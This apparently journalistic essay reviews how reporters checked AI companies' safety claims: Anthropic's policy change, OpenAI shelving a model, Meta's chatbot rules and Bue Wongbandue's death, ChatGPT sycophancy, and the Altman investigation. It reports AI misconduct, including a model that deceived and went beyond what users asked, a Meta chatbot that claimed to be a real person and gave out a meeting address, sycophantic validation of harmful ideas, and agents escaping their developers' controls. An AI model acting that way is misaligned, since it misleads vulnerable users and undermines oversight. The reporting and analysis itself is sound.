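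Anthropic was open about the change, which is better than breaking a promise in secret. The argument for changing the policy is also reasonable. If one careful lab stops and the others carry on, less careful companies may end up building the most powerful systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep. If a company can withdraw the promise as soon as that happens, its staff, customers and regulators should not have relied on it much. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, which tests labs' models, had reviewed an early draft. He told TIME that the change showed Anthropic believed it needed to "shift into triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with AI's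 capabilities.

The new policy makes some of Anthropic's promises easier to check, because a reporter can see whether a risk report appears on time and the policy provides for outside reviews of the reports. But it is harder to check whether Anthropic must consider a delay, because that now depends partly on whether the company thinks it is ahead of its rivals, which it can always deny.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

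Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted his resignation letter on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Views count how often a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read the whole letter, but few newspaper investigations reach an audience near that size.

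Coxon's warning was largely a judgment about the future, so reporters could not check it as they had checked the 20%. It gained credibility when colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with it. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company had no concrete plan for controlling AI more intelligent than its developers. Two of his colleagues expressed similar concerns.

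Hubinger's extinction estimate is one expert's opinion, but his statement about the missing plan describes Anthropic today, and a senior researcher in that field should know whether such a plan exists. In 2024, most insiders who made comparable statements about OpenAI asked reporters not to name them.

The News International credits Coxon with getting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune to back the same bill, which would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose catastrophic risks. He probably helped, but Congress already had other reasons to act, because AI agents had recently escaped their developers' controls in several well-publicized incidents. Business Standard's headline, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), made a similar connection, but the Reuters story below it was about Senator Josh Hawley's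 inquiry into a July security breach involving OpenAI.

New York's city council also invited Coxon to testify on October 5, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report on the plans as *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, which reporters cannot do. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of any penalties the city recovered from AI companies.

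### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI confirmed the story the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked it to do without checking back for further instructions.

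OpenAI appears to have applied a safety standard here even though it meant giving up a launch. It held back a model that had failed, whereas two years earlier, in 2024, it had planned a party for GPT-4o before the tests began. Jain also said that OpenAI wanted safety during internal development as well as after release, which matters because a deceptive model can cause trouble for the staff testing it.

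The decision to delay the model may have been partly commercial. Customers don't want a model that misleads them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have delayed it for the sake of the product alone. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself, and it confirmed the decision only after the Journal reported it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter recorded the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A reporter would need the test results for both models to find out whether the later one met the same standard or OpenAI had lowered it.

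## Internal papers on chatbot harm at Meta and OpenAI

The safety promises that reporters checked at OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly about future dangers. By 2025 reporters were also asking what AI companies knew about harm to people already using their chatbots. On August 14, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published two articles about Meta, one on its internal rules for chatbots and the other on a man who died after setting out to meet a chatbot. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both.

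Horwitz had covered Meta for six years and broken the Facebook Files story at The Wall Street Journal. He said in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that he had been at Reuters for less than two months and that the chatbot project had "spanned two employers".

### What Meta's rules allowed

The rules filled a document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to train the Meta AI assistant and the chatbot characters on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The document gave examples of requests, with acceptable and unacceptable replies to each. Horwitz explained to Hendrix that an acceptable reply was one Meta would tolerate without adjusting the model, even if it wasn't a good reply.

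According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and gave sample lines for romantic role-play with a minor. A chatbot was also allowed to praise the body of an eight-year-old, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules covered children under 13 even though Meta offered its chatbots only to people aged 13 and older.

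Other rules covered false or offensive material. A chatbot was allowed to say that advanced colon cancer is usually treated by poking the stomach with healing crystals, because no Meta policy required information to be accurate. The rules banned hate speech, with an exception that let the assistant argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". The rules were stricter about celebrities. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the assistant could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

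Reuters asked Meta about the document in early August. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed it was genuine and said the company had since removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. Horwitz did not tell Hendrix how he got the document, but after Meta's confirmation readers no longer had to rely on an anonymous source for its contents.

Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualized children, but he admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Some of the people who approved the 200-page document may never have read its examples about children. But contractors were using those examples to train the chatbots, so they went into the product even if approving them was a mistake.

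Meta kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. It would not give Reuters the revised document, so outsiders could not check the new wording.

### The man who went to meet a chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, whose friends called him Bue, was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighborhood. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York, but wouldn't tell his wife who the friend was.

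The friend was Big sis Billie, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. Meta had developed it from an earlier character it created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Bue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and according to his daughter every reply after that was flirtatious. He told the chatbot he had had a stroke and was confused. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it assured him it was and gave him a street address and a door code. On the evening of March 25 he fell while hurrying to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

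Bue's family found the conversation on his phone the day after his fall and gave Horwitz the full transcript of about a thousand words. Horwitz interviewed Bue's wife and daughter separately. Meta declined to comment on the death.

A notice at the top of the transcript warned that AI generated the messages, and the letters "AI" appeared under the chatbot's name. But the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to its picture.

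The transcript shows why Bue left home, but the chatbot's responsibility for his death is less clear. He was already confused, and he died from a fall. Horwitz himself told Hendrix that the death involved "a lot of bad luck". The chatbot's behavior is more clearly connected to Meta's rules. Big sis Billie claimed to be a real person and proposed meeting Bue, and Horwitz found nothing in the document that prohibited chatbots from doing either.

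### What the test accounts added

Four months after Bue died, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie, which suggested a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. Horwitz also registered an account to a fictitious 14-year-old to see what Meta's rules on romantic role-play meant for minors in practice, according to Ax (2026), in *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations*.

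To test a chatbot, a reporter opens an account with a chosen age, talks to the chatbot and saves its replies. Meta's rules showed what the company was willing to permit, but they couldn't show what a teenager would see, because a model does not always behave as its trainers intend. A test can show what the chatbot tells a particular account on a particular day. It can also show whether a company has fixed a problem, even if the company keeps its new rules secret.

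Companies can object that the tester provoked the result. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal, where Horwitz still worked, had published tests in which Meta's chatbots took part in sexual role-play with users who said they were underage. The AI Incident Database reproduces a passage in which a Meta spokesman called this way of using the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". That answer was much less convincing by August, because Meta's own staff had thought romantic conversations with children likely enough to write examples of them, and Bue had not asked for romance.

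Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called documents like Meta's some of the best available evidence of how AI systems can be expected to behave. He understood why Meta had kept this one confidential but wished AI labs were more open about these decisions.

Reuters found some figures on the chatbots themselves that showed how often people used them, which neither the rules nor a test could show. In late August it reported that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and faces of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without their permission. KSL published the article as *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Users had made many of the chatbots, but a product leader in Meta's AI division had made at least three, including two of Swift. Stone said the employee's chatbots were for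 product testing. Public counters showed that users had interacted with her chatbots more than 10 million times in total, a high number for a test, but didn't show how many of those conversations were romantic.

Reuters spent several weeks testing the celebrity chatbots, which often insisted they were the real people. Stone said Meta allowed such characters if it labeled them as parodies, but Reuters found some without a label. Meta removed the employee's chatbots soon after Reuters began trying them and deleted about a dozen of the celebrity ones shortly before publication. Testers therefore need to keep good records, because a company may take a chatbot down before readers can try it.

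### Senators, attorneys general and Meta's changes

The day after the first two articles appeared, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) gave Meta until September 19 to hand over every draft of the standards. He also demanded records showing who had decided to change them, when and why. Reuters had established which departments approved the rules, but a Senate subcommittee was better placed to find out who had argued for the passages on children.

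Eleven senators from both parties then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the lack of safeguards, according to *Bennet, Schatz, Colleagues Press Meta for Safeguards Around Children’s Engagement* (2025), from Senator Bennet's office. Senator Edward Markey's office sent another letter, which cited Horwitz's article and reminded Zuckerberg that Markey had already written to him about chatbots in September 2023.

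On August 25, 44 attorneys general warned Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, who led the group, said that a company could fix an algorithm that went astray, but that it was worse for the people running a company to "adopt guidelines that affirmatively authorize grooming". *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), from his office, gets the number of states slightly wrong, because Quartz lists signatories from 42 states and two territories. It also says Meta allowed romantic role-play with children as young as eight, but Reuters had given that age for the example about praising a child's body, not for the role-play.

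Meta made further changes over the next five months. At the end of August, it said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with minors or discuss suicide and self-harm with them, and temporarily limiting which characters teenagers could use. Reuters' *Meta to add new AI safeguards after teen safety concerns* (2025) quoted Stone saying longer-term measures would follow. In October, the company announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with AI characters. Fortune reported that parents would get "insights" into what their children discussed but could not read the conversations.

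In January 2026 Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it developed a version for them limited to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, according to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026). The pause also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. It did not cover the main Meta AI assistant, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, even though the leaked rules had applied to it too.

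### What the New Mexico emails showed about Zuckerberg

Citing two anonymous sources, Horwitz had reported in August that Zuckerberg scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. On January 26, 2026, a New Mexico court released internal Meta messages that supported his report. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had obtained them through discovery in his lawsuit against Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on its platforms.

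Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. In March 2024 one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the AI division's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Employees were also working on romance chatbots for users under 18.

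These messages make it harder to accept Stone's explanation that the rules on children were simply an error. Staff were discussing romantic chatbots for minors as a planned product more than a year before Reuters asked about the rules. The parental controls Meta announced in October 2025 resembled what its employees had requested 19 months earlier.

Other senior people had objected to parts of the plan. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that it was not "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic companions that were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

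Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He also attacked the Reuters headline that Zuckerberg had blocked curbs on "sex-talking chatbots for minors". In posts reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026), he pointed out that, according to a message in the Reuters article, Zuckerberg thought chatbots should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with young people.

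Stone had a point about the headline, since Zuckerberg had apparently supported one important restriction while rejecting another. But Stone left out an ambiguity in the message, which said that explicit conversations should be off limits to "at least younger teens" without making clear whether 16- and 17-year-olds would have the same protection. The filing also contained nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, so both sides were relying on what employees said he had decided.

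Meta must pay $942 million in the court case, according to a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice. The total includes a $375 million civil penalty after a jury's verdict and $567 million for young people's mental health. Chatbots were only one part of the case, which also covered addiction and sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms, so Reuters deserves little of the credit for the result.

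### The Pulitzer Prize and the advertising investigation

On May 4, 2026, Horwitz and Engen Tham, a Reuters correspondent in Shanghai, won the Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting. The board had just revived the category, last awarded in 2006, because it felt other prizes were neglecting sustained coverage of a single subject, according to Poynter (2026).

Four of the six winning articles that The Pulitzer Prizes reprint are about fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms. Horwitz wrote both chatbot articles alone, and Tham shared the byline on an investigation of scam advertising from China.

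The advertising stories also combined documents with tests. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its systems banned an advertiser only if they predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. When the certainty was lower, Meta charged suspected advertisers higher prices, which was supposed to discourage them but also earned the company more from each advertisement. Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but would not provide it.

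Horwitz tested Meta's defenses by placing advertisements for investment returns of 10% a week. He used his own name, told the advertising agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules, and had lawyers check the text. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 users. He told everyone who replied that he was a reporter and that such returns were too good to be true.

One of the documents also shows how Meta skewed a check by Japanese regulators, who were searching its public library of advertisements for scams. Meta's staff worked out which words the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. They wanted to make problem advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that Meta removed these advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, which is true according to the documents. Even so, the regulators'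 searches would have made the whole platform look cleaner than it was, and the regulators could have learned why only from an internal document.

Ax, writing for Reuters, credits the series with starting investigations and lawsuits around the world. Meta says it removed the passages on children after Horwitz sent his questions and before the public had heard of the passages, although Ax writes that Meta changed its chatbot rules in response to the outcry.

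### What OpenAI's staff knew

In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) examined OpenAI's decisions. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

OpenAI began studying ChatGPT's effect on its users well before the crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a voice feature announced in May 2024 prompted the company's first study of the subject. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to several colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief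 strategy officer, told the Times that this "got it on our radar" (quoted by the blog reallyducksoup, 2025).

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also raised concerns about that spring's model, which the Times describes as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users behave with different versions of a product, users kept coming back to the new model, and OpenAI then overruled the team. On April 25 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed users' harmful ideas, according to Georgetown Law.

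The A/B tests did not resolve the tone team's objection. People return to a chatbot they find useful, but someone who believes it is revealing the mysteries of the universe will return too, perhaps more often. The Times reported that OpenAI had not seen how many disturbing conversations were taking place. That is plausible for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but the company had not fully tested the model for sycophancy, an omission that reportedly shocked some AI experts.

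OpenAI has since made ChatGPT safer. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the investigation, asks in its introduction whether a safer ChatGPT will hurt the company's growth.

The Times had many sources, including a senior executive who let the reporters name him. But people interviewed after the event may remember their own warnings as clearer than they were, because they know how things turned out. The Meta employees who objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024 had put their concerns in writing at the time.

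In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later became the suspect in a shooting in Canada. This warning was much more specific than the tone team's concern about a model's effect on users in general.

The flag is strong evidence that people at OpenAI were concerned about the account, but weaker evidence that they could have predicted a shooting, since staff at such a large service may flag many users who never hurt anyone. Judging whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable requires comparing what this user wrote with what other flagged users wrote, and with the company's rules on when to call the police.

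## The New Yorker's investigation of Sam Altman, April 2026

On April 6, 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow, who helped expose the film producer Harvey Weinstein, and Andrew Marantz, a staff writer at the magazine. They asked whether Altman told the truth to his directors, staff and business partners, while earlier reporters had mostly checked whether OpenAI kept particular promises.

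The investigation focused mainly on Altman's brief dismissal. In November 2023 OpenAI's board suddenly fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid". The directors would not explain further, even to Microsoft, the company's main financial backer. Altman rallied investors and returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. More than two years later, the public knew roughly what the board had accused him of but had seen little of its evidence.

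### How Farrow and Marantz worked

The two reporters spent 18 months on the article and interviewed more than 100 people with firsthand knowledge of how Altman did business. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow says sources were very wary of going on the record at first but spoke much more openly by the end. Altman talked to the reporters more than a dozen times, counting the final fact check. Farrow says he left some material out after Altman persuaded him that it could be sensationalist even if it was true.

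The reporters also obtained two sets of internal documents. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had compiled roughly 70 pages of memos for the board before it fired Altman. Dario Amodei had assembled more than 200 pages of notes and other papers about his time at OpenAI, which he left in 2020 before co-founding Anthropic.

Farrow and Marantz also spent months looking into lurid rumors about Altman's private life. Prominent executives repeated the rumors as common knowledge, and intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of them paid by him, were circulating dossiers. The reporters found no evidence for the rumors and reported that rivals were spreading them, which is a reason to trust how they handled other claims from Altman's competitors.

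The blog post *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) called the article a rehash of the board's old complaint and said the reporters should have covered AI's effect on the economy instead of "personality quirks and office drama". NonZero Newsletter noted that many of the people who accused Altman of duplicity were anonymous. The accusation was old, but the documents let readers judge the evidence for it.

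### What the documents can prove

Sutskever's and Amodei's papers are valuable mainly because they date from the time of the events they describe or soon afterwards. Like the Meta employees' written objections to romantic chatbots, they are less prone to hindsight than later recollections. Amodei took his notes while he worked at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew, so Anthropic's later success cannot have influenced them.

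Such records may still be one-sided. Amodei was already in conflict with Altman, and people in a dispute tend to write down what helps their case. Sutskever wrote his memos to persuade the directors. Someone looking for examples of dishonesty will not record the many times a colleague told the truth. The messages in the files are therefore better evidence than the conclusions Sutskever drew from them.

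Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that both men now compete with Altman. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Both could gain if investors and researchers stopped trusting Altman. Their companies did not exist when they wrote these papers, so commercial rivalry doesn't explain why they made the accusations, but it could affect what they say about the papers today. But Sutskever is also one of OpenAI's largest known individual shareholders, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and would lose money if the accusations hurt the company.

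### Honesty with the board and colleagues

One of Sutskever's memos begins with a list of things that Altman did in "a consistent pattern", starting with "Lying". Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Besides these opinions, the papers contain examples. Altman had offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who should appear on a livestream, according to the Australian Computer Society.

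Farrow describes another incident in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, based on the account of someone who was in the room. Altman called in Amodei and his sister, who also worked at OpenAI, and accused them of working against him. He named another executive as his source. They fetched the executive, who denied saying it, and Altman then denied making the claim.

Marantz says the memos do not contain "a single smoking gun", and some of the examples are trivial. Colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke. The argument depends on how many people independently noticed the same habit. Some of the critics had helped Altman get his job back, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss as the kind of grievance a reporter could find in any large company.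 One prominent investor said that they had given him the benefit of the doubt in 2023 and that he had not changed enough since.

Altman did not deny the habit. He told the reporters that he was a people-pleaser who disliked conflict, that this had caused problems, especially early in his career, and that he had at least partly moved past it. His explanation fits the two job offers, which would have pleased both candidates, but it fits less well with what he told Farrow about an investigation into his own dismissal.

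The directors who left after Altman's return had demanded that investigation as a condition of leaving. The law firm WilmerHale conducted it but reported its findings only orally. OpenAI published a press release of about 800 words, which described a breakdown in trust. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone had heard the findings apart from the two directors who oversaw the review, both of whom Altman had helped to install. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board later had heard them. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow also thinks it was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed.

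This is a more useful example than the table tennis, because only a few people joined the board after the review, and each of them knows whether anyone briefed them and could easily settle the question. The reporters also heard that one director apparently wanted to vote against turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, but that the minutes recorded an abstention after a lawyer warned that a vote against could attract too much scrutiny. OpenAI disputes this.

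Business partners had similar complaints. OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon on the same day it reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to some of its models. Microsoft executives told the reporters that OpenAI could not deliver what it had promised Amazon without using those models. Microsoft later said publicly that it believed OpenAI understood its legal obligations.

### Safety procedures and safety teams

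Former directors also accused Altman of deceiving them about safety procedures. The Atlantic had reported part of this in May 2025 in an article adapted from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the article's finding that Altman had not been "forthcoming" with the board about several matters, including a breach of the rules of OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Hao, Farrow and Marantz may have spoken to some of the same people, so the New Yorker's report may not be fully independent of The Atlantic's.

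Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI's leaders had once considered selling AGI to the highest international bidder, which would have pitted the United States, China and Russia against one another. Some employees threatened to quit over the idea. OpenAI replied that it had considered many ideas and never carried this one out. According to Marantz, part of the company's defense was that it had talked about giving the technology to these countries, not selling it. Companies discuss many bad ideas they never adopt, so the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do, but the company's reply confirms that the discussion took place.

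The claims about safety teams are much easier to check. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. That October OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which the article calls Superalignment's successor, in February 2026.

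Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had only seven members and that its job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Its leader became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and the others moved to different teams. Disbanding the team was a loss, but it was not a replacement for a team that researched how to control very capable AI.

The reporters found another sign of change in OpenAI's Form 990, the annual tax return for American nonprofits. OpenAI had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities and had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Readers can compare the forms themselves instead of trusting an anonymous source. The wording shows how OpenAI chose to describe itself, but not how many people worked on safety or how well they did it.

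When the reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told them that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety thinking, but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." In 2024, the company had defended disbanding its Superalignment team by saying that the researchers could do the same work in other teams. If they were still doing that work, the representative should have been able to name one.

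### What Altman asked governments to do

Altman used to ask governments to regulate him. National security officials from Joe Biden's administration told Farrow and Marantz that he had pressed the White House for stricter rules than those in Biden's executive order on AI. But in the first days of Donald Trump's second term, OpenAI announced enormous new data centers and joined the administration's push to develop AI faster. Farrow says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also given heavily to political groups that oppose regulation.

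Marantz thinks that Altman was "either lying then or lying now". David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, suggested to him another possibility, that Altman had changed his mind, perhaps because new research had made him less worried. Marantz answered that Altman had not offered this explanation. Altman had instead begun to use "alignment", which once meant stopping AI from killing people, for problems such as social media algorithms that tempt people to waste time. Altman said in his defense that he had to adapt to changing circumstances. Farrow now considers Altman opposed to regulation, but adds that Altman would dispute this.

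OpenAI's lobbying record is better evidence than guesses about what Altman believed. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* lists several examples. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set safety standards for frontier labs, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm caused by its models if it had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly or intentionally. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 before Trump returned to office, so the change of president cannot fully explain the difference between what Altman requested in public and what his company did. Still, a company can want national rules and sincerely oppose a particular state's bill.

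### The fellowship and the attack on Altman's home

At 12:12 p.m. on the day the article appeared, OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship on social media. According to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026), outside researchers would receive a stipend, computing resources and mentors from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, and would have to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. They would not have access to OpenAI's internal systems.

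Farrow drew attention to the timing. OpenAI must have planned the program before that morning, because it had already arranged office space in Berkeley and an application form. But it knew from the fact-checking that the article was coming, so it may have chosen the day deliberately. It had also bought a technology talk show a few days earlier. The fellows could do useful research, but without internal access they could not check whether OpenAI followed its own safety procedures, which was the point in dispute. The Next Web found no public reply from the company to the article's specific claims.

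Early on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and made threats there. Two days later, police arrested two people after someone fired a shot from a car near the house. Some news outlets called this a second attack on Altman, but OpenAI said the shooting had nothing to do with him.

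Hours after the fire, Altman wrote a blog post, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length. He mentioned "an incendiary article about me" and said someone had warned him it made things more dangerous for him. He had brushed the warning aside, but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He also admitted to some of what his critics had described. He wrote that he was not proud of avoiding conflict or of how he had handled his dispute with the old board, and he apologized to the people he had hurt.

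Mother Jones (2026) called the link between the article and the attack unsubstantiated. Altman soon softened his criticism a little, writing on X that "incendiary" had been a "bad word choice" after a "tough day", according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, made a broader complaint, asking the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

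The suspect's own writing suggests that the article did not motivate him. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report from court documents that he opposed AI and wrote about "our impending extinction", whereas Farrow and Marantz had mostly written about whether Altman told the truth. Platformer pointed out that Altman himself had warned since 2015 that superhuman AI might end humanity. Altman was still calling fear of AI "justified" in the blog post. Nobody has published evidence that the article influenced when the suspect acted or whom he chose, though it might have.

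Farrow gave his interview to The Verge before he knew the full extent of the attacks. When asked about the growing tension over AI, he said that "nobody should be violent or threatening". He also told WNYC that the article was not a hit piece and that he had not come away thinking of Altman as a villain.

Critics of the press had a stronger case against The San Francisco Standard than against The New Yorker. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* condemned the Standard for printing Altman's address and a photograph of his house in its report on the second incident. An address is directly useful to an attacker, and it told readers nothing they needed to know. Farrow and Marantz, however, could not have examined whether Altman was fit to run OpenAI without repeating unpleasant things that people said about him.

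### What the Musk trial confirmed

Three weeks after the article appeared, a court in Oakland began choosing a jury for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk had given $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit and accused its leaders of betraying the charity by creating a for-profit company. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo OpenAI's restructuring and make the defendants pay its nonprofit foundation up to $134 billion, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

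Several people whom reporters had written about for years now had to answer questions under oath. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony. Fortune (2026) reported what Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said in a video recording. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* covers Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer.

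| Earlier claim | What witnesses said under oath | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever wrote a memo accusing Altman of repeated lying | Sutskever confirmed it and said that the board had requested the document | Confirmed |
| The board fired Altman for many small reasons, not one large one | Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to the board's oversight | Confirmed |
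| Other senior executives distrusted Altman | Murati said that he sowed "chaos" and distrust, and Sutskever said that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time" | Confirmed |
| Altman's opponents backed down for the sake of money | Sutskever said that he supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed | Contradicted in Sutskever's case |
| Altman misled people about safety procedures | Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", a general judgment | Left open by the verdict |

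The testimony is most useful as evidence that the leaked papers were genuine. The New Yorker had quoted a message saying that Altman's behavior did not create an environment "conducive to the creation of a safe" AGI, and Sutskever used nearly the same words in court. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* says his document was 52 pages long, while the magazine described roughly 70 pages of memos. Sutskever may have written more than one document, or the two counts may treat attachments differently.

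A genuine memo can still contain mistakes. Unlike an anonymous source, Sutskever risked prosecution for lying when he repeated his accusation under oath, but his testimony didn't independently confirm it. Toner and Murati provide further support, although neither is entirely independent of Sutskever. Toner said the board's decision began partly with concerns he confided to her, according to Click2Houston (2026). Murati had long been talking to him about removing Altman.

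Sutskever's explanation for changing sides also deserves some caution. Farrow had told The Verge that many people who raised concerns about Altman "wanted in on the profit train", though he said he was not singling Sutskever out. Sutskever owned a great deal of OpenAI stock, so saving the company also saved his fortune, and he may have cared about both.

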